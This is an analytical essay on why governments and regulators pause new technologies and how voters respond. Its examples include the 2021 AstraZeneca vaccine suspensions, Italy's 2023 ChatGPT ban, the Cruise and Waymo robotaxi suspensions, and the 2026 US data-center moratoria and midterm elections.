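Italy's decision is the best evidence that governments were copying one another. The health minister, Roberto Speranza, had vouched for the AstraZeneca vaccine for days before his German counterpart phoned to say that Germany was suspending it, according to The New York Times' *Europe’s vaccine suspension may be driven as much by politics as science* (2021). Italy suspended it the same day. Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines agency, told the newspaper La Repubblica that the vaccine was safe and that Italy had suspended it because several European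 countries, including Germany and France, had preferred to. "The choice is a political one," he said, according to Prentis's *Italian regulator says AstraZeneca vaccine suspensions are 'political'*.

Under the voting rule given earlier, a neighbor's pause makes it riskier to carry on. If Italy had continued and more people had died of clots, people would have asked why Speranza ignored what Germany, France and Spain had seen. Pausing also becomes less politically damaging, because critics can't point to neighbors who are vaccinating faster. Each country that stops gives the next one more reason to stop, even if nobody learns anything new about the vaccine.

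However, Germany had found a few cases of an unusual, serious clot, and a minister with fewer cases at home could reasonably take them into account. Italy also had a worrying case: a teacher had died soon after being vaccinated, and the Piedmont region had suspended a batch the day before. Magrini had a reason to play down the medical grounds, since his agency was about to ask Italians to take the vaccine again. But his agency existed to judge such evidence, and he thought the vaccine safe. The national suspension also came on the day of the German call, so fear of standing alone probably explains its timing better than the clots do.

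The EMA's ruling let governments resume together too, and most did within days. The suspicion was partly right, because scientists later confirmed that the vaccine caused very rare clots combined with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Denmark and Norway never resumed, and from April a dozen European countries restricted the vaccine for younger people.

An invented calculation shows why age mattered. Suppose Covid kills 50 out of every million unvaccinated older people in a week, and the vaccine prevents 80% of those deaths. Delaying a million older people's doses by a week then causes about 40 extra deaths. If the vaccine's clots kill two people per million, switching to another vaccine prevents only two deaths. Among people in their twenties, Covid might kill one in a million each week, so a week's delay causes 0.8 extra deaths and switching vaccines still prevents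 two. On these numbers, pausing would make sense only for the younger group. But the two clot deaths would be reported on the news, while nobody could identify the 40 older people who died because of the delay.

### What the suspensions did to confidence

Many experts warned that pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine would frighten people away from all Covid vaccines. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared the growth in vaccination after the pause in 19 countries that paused and restarted with the growth in nine that never paused, allowing for how many doses each country had received. In the countries that paused, uptake was 0.52% lower for first doses and 1.49% lower for both doses, but neither difference was statistically significant.

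Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, found a larger effect on people's stated intentions. They used surveys of more than 35,000 people in the EU, about a quarter of whom said they were unlikely to get vaccinated. That share rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspensions, but the increase mostly faded afterwards. People with high trust in science didn't react, while hesitancy among people with less trust rose by more than 8 points compared with the high-trust group.

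The two results can both be right. Poles who heard that Germany had suspended the vaccine may have worried as much as Spaniards who heard that Spain had. In that case, a comparison between countries that paused and countries that didn't would show no difference. Carrieri and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing all of Europe before and after the suspensions, but their method can't separate the effect of the suspensions from that of the news about clots, which would have spread anyway. A study by Petersen and others, which Carrieri and colleagues summarize, found that part of the rise in hesitancy was a response to other countries' suspensions. A country that kept vaccinating would therefore have suffered some of the loss of confidence without the protection from blame that a pause offered.

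Jain and Lorgelly's comparison also found that the countries that paused were richer and scored higher on an index of democracy, averaging 8.1 out of 10 against 7.1 for those that did not. Perhaps governments that voters can more easily remove are quicker to avoid visible deaths. Or perhaps western European health ministers, who often talk to each other, copied one another, and their countries happen to be rich and democratic.

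The United States faced a similar decision a month later with Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. On April 13 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause after six women, out of nearly seven million recipients, developed the same rare kind of clot. The agencies lifted it ten days later with a warning. A single federal recommendation covered every state, so no state had to decide whether to pause on its own. The pause also caused little disruption, because this vaccine accounted for less than 5% of the doses Americans had received and the country had plenty of the other two vaccines.

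Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked at more than three million around the time of the pause and then declined. It is hard to tell whether the pause caused the decline, as some commentators claimed, because many of the people most eager for a vaccine had already had one and every state paused, which left no comparison group. President Biden's approval stayed in the low to mid 50s in most national polls before and after. The pause affected fewer than one in twenty doses and was over in ten days, so it probably changed few voters' minds about him.

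### Italy and ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off access from Italy the next day.

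Within days, Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini, who leads the League, a party in the governing coalition, called the order "disproportionate" and said it was hypocritical because almost all online services raise privacy questions, according to iTnews Asia's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*. He also argued that if only one of the EU's 27 countries had acted, either the other 26 were asleep or Italy had gone too far, as Futurism's *AI Italiano* reports.

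Salvini, the deputy prime minister, could criticize the order because the Garante is independent of the government. If a minister had signed it, he would have been attacking his own colleagues. An independent agency lets politicians see whether a pause is popular before deciding whether to support it. That November, the same government publicized its ban on cultivated meat, which was not on sale in Italy. ChatGPT already had users and businesses that supported it, and Salvini took their side. This fits the idea that politicians prefer to halt products that nobody will miss.

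On April 11 the Garante set its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about how it used data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age, according to the regulator's own statement (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI met the immediate demands, and service resumed on April 28, four weeks after it stopped.

### What four weeks without ChatGPT cost

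Because the order was sudden and applied in only one country, economists could use it as a natural experiment. The first result came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two business days after the order, Italian programmers with a listed employer or other organization were about 50% less likely to release a finished version of their software, but their release rate then recovered. They may have lost time setting up tools that disguise a user's location, since searches for these tools rose sharply in Italy.

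But only 2.4% of these programmers made a release on a typical day, so the 50% drop amounted to 1.2 percentage points, and the paper's broader measures of output showed no significant change. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 programmers and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, and were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days. Experienced ones closed slightly fewer "issues", the bugs and small tasks that programmers list for each other.

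Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to wrong answers that they couldn't recognize as wrong. Their study covers only four working days after the order, and programmers could still use GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of software developers, estimated that the order cut productivity in Italy by 8.7% just after it began. These estimates differ on whether the order harmed programmers' work overall, and all of them are for the chatbots of early 2023, which were far less capable than today's.

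Share prices pointed to a larger cost. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that, during the four-week pause, shares in Italian companies where ChatGPT could do or speed up more of the work performed about 9% worse than shares in similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The effect was largest for small and young companies.

A loss of 9% is much more than four weeks without a chatbot should cost. A company that earned no profit for four weeks would lose about a thirteenth of a year's profit, so if investors value it at 15 years of profit, its shares should fall by about 0.5%. Either investors expected Italy to keep restricting AI, or something else was pushing these shares down. Bertomeu and colleagues lean toward the first explanation because the shares didn't recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. They found no significant change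 in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole, perhaps because large companies gained when smaller rivals struggled. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts, who issued fewer and less accurate forecasts from Italy during the ban. Its abstract doesn't mention the 9% loss.

Bertomeu complained in WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) that nobody had asked the Garante to act and that it had consulted neither the people affected nor elected officials. This is a reasonable criticism of the process, but agencies are independent partly so that they can act without asking politicians first. Voters also had little chance to react, because ChatGPT came back before most people could have noticed any harm from the pause, and Italians could not vote the Garante out in any case.

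Within weeks of the Garante's order, OpenAI published a privacy notice and introduced an opt-out from training and an age check. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order for these changes. In late 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and told it to run a six-month information campaign, but Rome's civil court annulled the decision on March 18, 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

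The court held that Italy should have passed the case to Ireland in February 2024, when Ireland's regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. Under EU rules, a company with a base in one member country answers mainly to that country's regulator. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Other countries' data-protection authorities had handed over their files, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), so the Garante was again acting alone. In Carpenter's terms, it had gained a reputation for protecting people but damaged its reputation for following procedure.

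### Cruise

The problem is harder with driverless cars, because they may be safer than what people will use instead if a regulator halts them. California has halted them twice, and the first time the company's honesty was in dispute as well as the safety of its cars.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise denied this.

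Less than two months before the accident, another state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, had voted to let Cruise and Waymo sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the objections of city officials. The accident made that vote look like a wrongful approval with an identifiable victim. But the argument over the footage moved attention from the regulators' judgment to the company's conduct. It also gave the DMV a reason to act that did not depend on how Cruise's cars compared with human drivers, because a regulator that doubts a company's honesty can't rely on its safety figures. Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide, its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the service a year later.

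### Waymo and the safer product

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a much better record when the DMV acted against it. On November 5, 2026, three of its driverless cars entered a construction zone on a closed stretch of Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in the state until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

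Waymo's own figures show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Suppose the 82% held on freeways, and human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over the distance that Waymo's freeway passengers travel. Waymo's cars would have 18, so if the order puts all of those passengers into cars with human drivers, it causes 82 extra injury crashes. The people injured would blame the driver who hit them rather than the DMV. But if a Waymo car killed a road worker in a closed lane, the DMV would have to explain why it had let the cars back onto freeways after similar incidents in May.

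The true number is probably smaller, because some passengers will take a Waymo by slower streets or stay at home. The 82% is also a weak guide to freeways, because most of Waymo's record comes from city streets. Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers only in November 2025 (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

A better argument for the order than the risk of blame is that a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still have a dangerous weakness that every car shares. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the fault, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, but the correction had not worked. The order was also much narrower than Cruise's suspension, since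 it allowed Waymo's city rides to continue. If barring the cars from freeways for a few months makes Waymo fix the fault sooner, the order could prevent more injuries than it causes.

The DMV doesn't seem to have sought credit for the order. It issued the order eight days after the November election but didn't announce it until November 17, when a video of the car dodging the highway patrol was already spreading on social media. Its behavior looks more like that of the officials who quietly paused virus research in 2014.

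Public perception of these cars is likely to lag behind their safety record. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road, while the crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Residents read about accidents one at a time and have no reason to work out the rate per mile, so a politician who cites the growing number of crashes will be easier to understand than one who cites the falling rate.

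State agencies regulate driverless cars in California, so elected officials have taken opposing sides without having to decide anything. Before Waymo's freeway service opened, State Senator Dave Cortese accused the company of "risking the ultimate tragedy", while the mayor of San Jose, Matt Mahan, had urged regulators to allow its cars in the city. Cortese can remind voters of his warning if a Waymo car kills someone on a freeway, while Mahan can't identify anyone whose life the cars saved.

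After California's order, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where the order did not apply, so officials there did not have to decide whether to follow California. Voters also lost a comparison that would have helped them judge whether the order was necessary, because Waymo no longer carries passengers in driverless cars on freeways in any state.

Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said in 2025 that she thought society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies were open about safety. If she is right, regulators have less to fear from wrongful approval than they seem to think. Cruise's history offers some support for her point about openness. The company lost its permits over an accident that the victim survived, after a dispute about what it had shown the regulator.

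## The United States data-center moratoria of 2026

Elected politicians led the 2026 pauses on data centers, whereas regulators had ordered the vaccine and robotaxi pauses without consulting voters. Many of these politicians campaigned on the issue, so the midterm elections of November 3 gave voters an unusually direct chance to reward or punish them. Several candidates who backed a pause won important races, but Democrats won almost everywhere that day, so it is hard to tell whether backing a pause helped them.

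### What the moratoria stopped

The moratoria applied to new buildings, so AI companies could keep developing and selling their systems, using existing data centers and building in states without a pause. New York's order covers only projects that could draw at least 50 megawatts, enough for about 45,000 homes, according to WXXI News. Candidates elsewhere also mostly promised to halt new construction. Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects, counted 56.7 gigawatts (56,700 megawatts) of capacity already under construction nationwide and considered it less exposed to the moratoria.

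Most opponents give local, practical reasons. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed data centers in their own communities, as did 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage, such as the use of scarce water, and 15% mentioned quality of life, including noise, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Brookings, a Washington think tank, 77% worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates. Some opposition is to AI itself. Chris Millay, an analyst quoted in CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections*, said that voters who see a politician supporting data centers wonder how they can trust him with their jobs.

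Electricity prices rose roughly 10% between early 2024 and the election, Scripps News reported, and analysts at Goldman Sachs expect data centers to keep pushing them up. Governments ordered or promised pauses before they knew how much the planned projects would raise prices.

Organized opposition was growing well before any state acted. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in roughly the next three months. Miquel Vila, who wrote the report, acknowledged that companies were also proposing far more projects, which gave more communities something to oppose, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025).

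### Maine's veto and New York's order

New York's moratorium on data centers was the country's first statewide one, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Maine would have had one earlier if its governor had not vetoed it. In April, Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop permits and construction for data centers of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027, while a state council studied their effects. Members of both parties voted for it, according to NEPM's *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026).

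Governor Janet Mills said she agreed with the idea of a moratorium but objected that the bill made no exception for a $550 million data center in the town of Jay, at a paper mill that had closed in 2023. Developers expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. Mills told legislators that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the Jay project, according to *Gov. Mills Vetoes Maine Data Center Ban* (Mishler, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, said that earlier votes had fallen short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the veto stood.

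Wilson's grid helps explain Mills's veto. The moratorium would have spread small benefits across Maine's electricity customers while taking a large, identifiable project away from one town. The project's developer, at least, thought Mills also expected blame for refusing the pause. Emails show that the developer solicited local letters of support to give her "cover" for the veto (O'Connor, 2026, *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'*). Politicians can need as much protection from blame for allowing a technology as for halting it.

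Associated Press' *Nation's first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine's governor* (2026) lists developers, chambers of commerce, technology companies, labor unions and electric utilities among the opponents of such bills. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, reduced some of that opposition by ordering a narrower moratorium than the legislature's. In May she had refused a moratorium because she didn't want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. In June the legislature passed a bill that covered data centers of 20 megawatts or more and required them to generate their own power, some of it renewable. Hochul's order in July raised the threshold to 50 megawatts and left out the power requirement.

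Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told WXXI News that it preferred Hochul's approach to the legislature's. The stricter bill probably made her pause less politically damaging, since the industry was comparing the two. The order still affected a lot of business. Bisnow reported it under the headline *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026), and Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) noted that more than 12 GW of large projects, including data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state.

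Hochul must decide on the legislature's bill by the end of December. She took no position on it before the election, so she could advertise a pause without accepting the bill's stricter terms or rejecting them in front of voters who wanted them. Her predecessor Andrew Cuomo handled fracking in much the same way in 2014.

### Candidates who changed their minds

By August, governors were changing their positions or taking more steps against data centers as the elections approached, according to the Associated Press's *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (2026). Texas had the most to lose because it has more planned data center capacity than any other state. Less than a year earlier, its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had boasted that a $40 billion investment by Google made the state "the epicenter of AI development" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

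In July 2026 Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat running against Texas Governor Greg Abbott, called on him to impose a moratorium by emergency order, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. In August, Abbott told ERCOT, which runs the state's electric grid, to audit every data center trying to connect, and paused new connections during the audit. On September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits as well. President Trump called the August decision "a mistake."

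An automated system kept issuing construction permits for about a month after the pause on permits began, including permits for 17 data centers, according to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026). Regulators then suspended those permits and switched to paper applications.

Hinojosa dismissed Abbott's order as an "election year pause," and her campaign website predicted that he would probably lift it right after the election. She beat him 57% to 41%. Ten days later, his office told the regulator that ERCOT had finished collecting information about the effects on communities, and the regulator resumed processing permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott's September letter had said that permits should wait until ERCOT "completes its review," and ERCOT's full report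 was not due until December 10.

What Abbott did after losing the election is better evidence of his motives than what he said before it, because he had no more votes to win. A governor who was seriously worried about the grid could have waited four more weeks for the report, though Abbott might answer that ERCOT already had responses from 93% of the 465 projects and that the rest would change little. The sequence still fits Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's account of pandering.

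Abbott's defeat doesn't show that the pause lost him votes. He might have done worse without it, as Merkel's party might have in Baden-Württemberg without her moratorium. Estimating the pause's effect in Texas, as Meyer and Schoen did for Germany, would require surveys of how Republican voters saw Abbott's position before and after August. But he was unlikely to gain much credit, because Hinojosa had demanded a moratorium first and promised a fuller one, so voters who cared about data centers had little reason to prefer Abbott.

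In Wisconsin, David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor, opposed any moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him on the issue. He then supported one, along with an end to the sales tax exemption for data centers, according to the Associated Press. He won the election. Francesca Hong, an earlier rival for the Democratic nomination, had called for a year-long moratorium and at one point led the race, according to Straight Arrow News' *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*. Crowley beat her, apparently before he changed his mind, so supporting a moratorium was not enough to win even the Democratic nomination.

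Pennsylvania's Republican candidate for governor, Stacy Garrity, had also been enthusiastic about data centers before she called for a moratorium on all of them. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that she went further than the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who signed an order to slow projects that refused to meet state standards. In October, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, a step that DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes as a de facto moratorium.

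### How much the issue weighed

Hochul's lead over her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, halved in Siena's polls after she ordered the pause, but the sample had also changed, as FOX 5 NY's *Hochul's lead over Blakeman drops from 20 to 10 points* noted. In September she led 50% to 41%. Siena also found that 63% of voters would not want a large data center in their area once the moratorium ended. Republicans were almost evenly divided, 43% in favor and 41% opposed, so Blakeman was not far out of line with his party when he criticized the pause.

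Hochul then won by about 20 points, some 11 points more than her lead in September, the month her advertisement about the moratorium appeared, according to Krichevsky (2026), *Hochul runs on halting data centers in new ad*. Four years earlier, when she had no moratorium to advertise, her lead shrank from 17 points in September to 11 in October, and she won by six, as a Siena pollster recalled in WAMC's *New Yorkers sound off on Gov race, data centers*. But a late national shift to Democrats is enough to explain her gain in 2026, when Democrats also beat expectations elsewhere. In Texas, which Cleanview had left off its list of ten close governor's races a month before the vote, the Democrat won by 16 points. Only 2% of New York's likely voters had called data centers their most important issue.

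In Indiana, too, most voters oppose new data centers but few rank the issue first. In an October poll reported in IPM's *Here's where Indiana candidates stand on data centers before Election Day* (2026), 69% of likely voters opposed new data centers, but only 5% named AI and data centers as their top concern, compared with 24% for government corruption and 20% for inflation.

The issue appears to carry more weight in national polls, mainly because they let respondents call several issues important. In the AP Voter Poll, about three-quarters of voters opposed a new data center in their community, and about a quarter called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called the issue major or crucial. That figure is consistent with the AP's because it includes people who chose "major," the weaker answer.

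The formula used earlier for New York shows how much the choice of poll matters. Suppose that one in ten of the people who call the issue crucial would change their vote because of a candidate's position on it, and that three-quarters of them want a pause and the rest don't. A candidate who backs a pause then gains 1.25 percentage points of the vote:

0.25 × 0.10 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.0125

The gain is 2.8 points using NBC's 56% and 0.1 points using the 2% from New York. The one-in-ten rate is invented and should be lower for people who merely call an issue major, so the estimate based on NBC's figure overstates the effect most. Even the largest of these gains would not have closed the gap in Texas, but any of the larger ones could decide a close race.

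Campaigns treated the issue as important. The Associated Press reported that they spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, and that Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one. Advertising can also increase the weight voters give to an issue, so the Election Day polls partly reflected the effect of the ads.

### Referendums and recalls

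Local referendums were the clearest evidence of what voters wanted. Redbud Consulting, a polling and data company, tracked 47 of them in 12 states, including 21 in Ohio. Voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 with complete counts, according to the Associated Press. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, used a slightly different list and counted 40 of 41. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* reported that only voters in Harwood, North Dakota, approved a data center.

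The measures ranged from a 180-day pause in a Maine town to a permanent ban on all new data centers in Hubbard, Ohio. Many Ohio proposals targeted only facilities that would use more than 25 megawatts, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities*. Voters in the city of Oregon, Ohio, approved such a cap after the developer Vantage said it would "seriously consider not being here" if the community didn't want it, so they evidently accepted that they might lose the investment.

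These places were mostly small. Across all the local measures, 265,967 people voted and 77% favored restrictions, according to *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. That is an average of fewer than 6,000 votes per measure. Opponents had gathered support before the measures reached the ballot, so the results are weaker evidence about towns without such opposition. Cleanview estimated that the measures directly affected at least 1.6 to 1.9 GW of capacity, counting only projects of known size. That minimum is about 1% of the planned capacity in Texas, Ohio and the other states whose governors backed a pause.

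Recall elections are better evidence than referendums of how voters treat politicians, because they remove a particular official. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled the mayor and two other commissioners on the same day that about 67% of voters backed a measure aimed at Meta's planned 1.4 GW data center. Voters in Urbana, Ohio, also recalled their mayor.

A single project can dominate politics in a small city, but not in a state with millions of voters. Piqua's voters also knew which officials had dealt with Meta. Both conditions make blame much easier to assign, and local officials elsewhere will probably take notice. But nobody has counted the mayors who approved data centers and kept their jobs without a recall, and there are probably many more than two.

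### Did backing a pause win governorships?

After the election, Data Center Watch (2026) reported in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* that 12 of the 34 declared winners for governor and 61 of the 393 for Congress supported a ban or moratorium. Other counts of governors are lower because some supporters attach conditions to a pause. More Perfect Union counted six winners, and Cleanview found nine states with a governor or governor-elect who had promised or imposed a pause.

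None of these counts shows that backing a pause helped. Some losing candidates also backed one, and in several states both candidates did, so a supporter was bound to win. The table lists the positions of the two main candidates in eight races.

| State | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Hochul (Democrat), had paused large projects | Blakeman (Republican), opposed the pause |
| Georgia | Bottoms (Democrat), pause on new construction | Jackson (Republican), leave it to each community |
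| New Mexico | Haaland (Democrat), moratorium on her first day | Hull (Republican), opposed a moratorium |
| Florida | Donalds (Republican), opposed a moratorium | Jolly (Democrat), statewide moratorium |
| Texas | Hinojosa (Democrat), moratorium until new laws pass | Abbott (Republican), had paused permits and grid connections |
| Ohio | Acton (Democrat), moratorium until projects meet conditions | Ramaswamy (Republican), halt to approvals on his first day |
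| Pennsylvania | Shapiro (Democrat), strict standards but no full moratorium | Garrity (Republican), moratorium on all projects |
| New Hampshire | Ayotte (Republican), moratorium through next year's budget | Warmington (Democrat), immediate moratorium |

The New Mexico positions come from KUNM's *Candidates for New Mexico governor outline plans for data centers* (2026), the New Hampshire positions from NHPR's *Where do NH candidates stand on AI and data centers?* (2026), and the Florida positions from the Washington Examiner's *As data centers sprout across the US*.

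In each of the first four races, a candidate who backed a pause faced one who opposed it or left the matter to local communities, and the candidate who backed it won three. But Cleanview notes that candidates who wanted a moratorium also lost in Oklahoma and Alabama, which makes three wins out of six. The party that already held the governorship kept it in all of those states except Georgia, which had not elected a Democratic governor since 1998.

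In the last four races, both candidates wanted restrictions but disagreed about how far or how fast to go. The candidate who promised tougher restrictions won only in Texas. Garrity lost in Pennsylvania, and Vivek Ramaswamy lost in Ohio although, according to CBS News, he had gone further on restrictions than his Democratic opponent, Amy Acton. In New Hampshire, the Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, won re-election in a very bad year for her party against a Democrat who wanted a faster moratorium. Her own support for a moratorium may have protected her from attack, or voters may just have liked her.

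Including Crowley, seven of the 14 candidates known to have backed some kind of pause in these states won. The sample is biased because reporters wrote about the races in which data centers were controversial. Still, a list of only the winners would suggest a much higher success rate.

Data Center Watch tracked 74 candidates for governor and 950 for Congress, enough to calculate win rates properly, but it published only the winners' positions, so win rates can't be computed from its figures. Of the 34 winning governors, 22 were Democrats, and 11 of those backed a ban or moratorium. Only one of the 12 Republican winners, Ayotte, did. Comparing Democrats only with other Democrats removes the most obvious source of confounding, a national swing to one party, but the result depends on the positions of the Democrats who lost.

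If each of the 12 winning Republicans beat one Democrat, 12 Democrats lost. If four of them had backed a pause, Democrats who backed one won 73% of their races (11 of 15) and the others won 58% (11 of 19). If eight had, the rates are reversed, and if six had, they are equal. At least two had, Warmington and Jolly, and the candidates in Oklahoma and Alabama may bring the total to four. The published data therefore don't show whether backing a pause helped Democrats, hurt them or made no difference.

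Even if every losing candidate's position were known, that would not show whether promising a moratorium affects a candidate's chances. A Democrat in a safe state may feel freer to promise one, and a Democrat who expects to lose may promise one as a gamble. A fair comparison would have to account for each state's past vote and the strength of each opponent.

### The Democratic landslide

*Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) described the election as the Democrats' biggest congressional landslide in half a century. When it was written, they had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats. They also took the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from Republicans. It would be difficult to explain such a large swing by data centers alone, because it happened in so many places and for so many offices.

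Prices are a more obvious cause. Gasoline averaged $4.11 a gallon, a record for an Election Day, after Iranian attacks disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Scripps News reported that about eight in ten voters said inflation had caused their household moderate or severe hardship, and about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue. The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) concluded that data centers had not decided the elections, although the debate about them had become tied to the cost of living.

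That tie makes the effect of data centers harder to separate from that of the cost of living. Hinojosa's best-known advertisement had a chatbot blame Abbott and data centers for rising electricity prices. A voter persuaded by it might tell a pollster that the cost of living decided their vote. Democrats could blame data centers for bills that voters already resented, and promise to pause construction in response.

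An article by four researchers in Talking Points Memo argues that the backlash helped Democrats because voters connect Republicans with an unpopular AI industry. Its evidence is the survey in which 65% opposed local data centers, which can't show that anyone changed their vote. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his victory. He may be right, since ranchers were worried about water. But he ran in Texas on the same day as Hinojosa, so he would have benefited from the same swing.

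Humans First, an advocacy group, took a more useful approach by comparing counties. It found an additional 2.2-point swing against Republicans in heavily Republican counties where companies had proposed data centers. Controlling for other differences reduced this to 1.1 points.

Controls removed half of the apparent effect, and better controls might remove more. Developers look for cheap land, water and power lines, and the counties that have them may have swung for other reasons. The Republican vote also had further to fall in the counties where it was highest. Humans First wanted to find that data centers mattered, so it would help if someone else repeated the analysis.

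The 1.1 points, if real, measure the effect of living near a proposed project. They don't show what happened to politicians who promised a pause, because a voter could punish Republicans for welcoming data centers without caring what the Democrat would do. To measure whether promising a pause wins votes, a study would have to compare similar counties where the candidates took different positions. The size of the effect is believable because it is close to the 1.25 points in the hypothetical calculation above, but that calculation depends on a guess.

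### What the pauses may cost

Opponents of the pauses had to argue about future losses. Abbott's pause began less than three months before the election and Hochul's less than four. Crews on existing sites kept working, and national data center capacity under construction rose 48% between December and June, according to The National. The 2026 elections therefore tested the popularity of announcing a pause, since voters have not yet lived with one long enough to judge the losses it causes.

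The nine states with a governor or governor-elect who backed a pause hold 158.6 GW of planned data-center capacity, 41% of the national total. Before the election, Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America’s Trillion Dollar AI Buildout* estimated that 67.4 GW of planned data centers represented more than $2 trillion of possible investment, or about $30 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the plans in the nine states would represent about $4.7 trillion.

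That figure is far above what the pauses are likely to cost. The planned data centers would have two and a half times the capacity of all those now operating in the country, and developers would probably never have built them all. A pause can also delay or move an investment without canceling it. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research thought Hinojosa's win could stall 13 GW in Texas, less than a sixth of what Cleanview counts as planned there.

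Economists were fairly calm about the pauses. Analysts at Oxford Economics told CBS News that longer timelines would not necessarily be bad for the economy. Stephen Dover of the investment company Franklin Templeton said that a slowdown might prevent some wasteful investment. Technology shares fell after the election, but the Associated Press attributed part of investors' worry to rising borrowing costs, so the fall is a poor measure of what investors expected from the pauses.

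Local losses are easier to see. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, warned that communities would miss out on tax revenue and payments from technology companies. For one town, the Jay project represented about 100 permanent jobs, or $5.5 million of investment per job. Data centers employ few people once construction ends, so construction workers have the strongest reason to oppose a pause.

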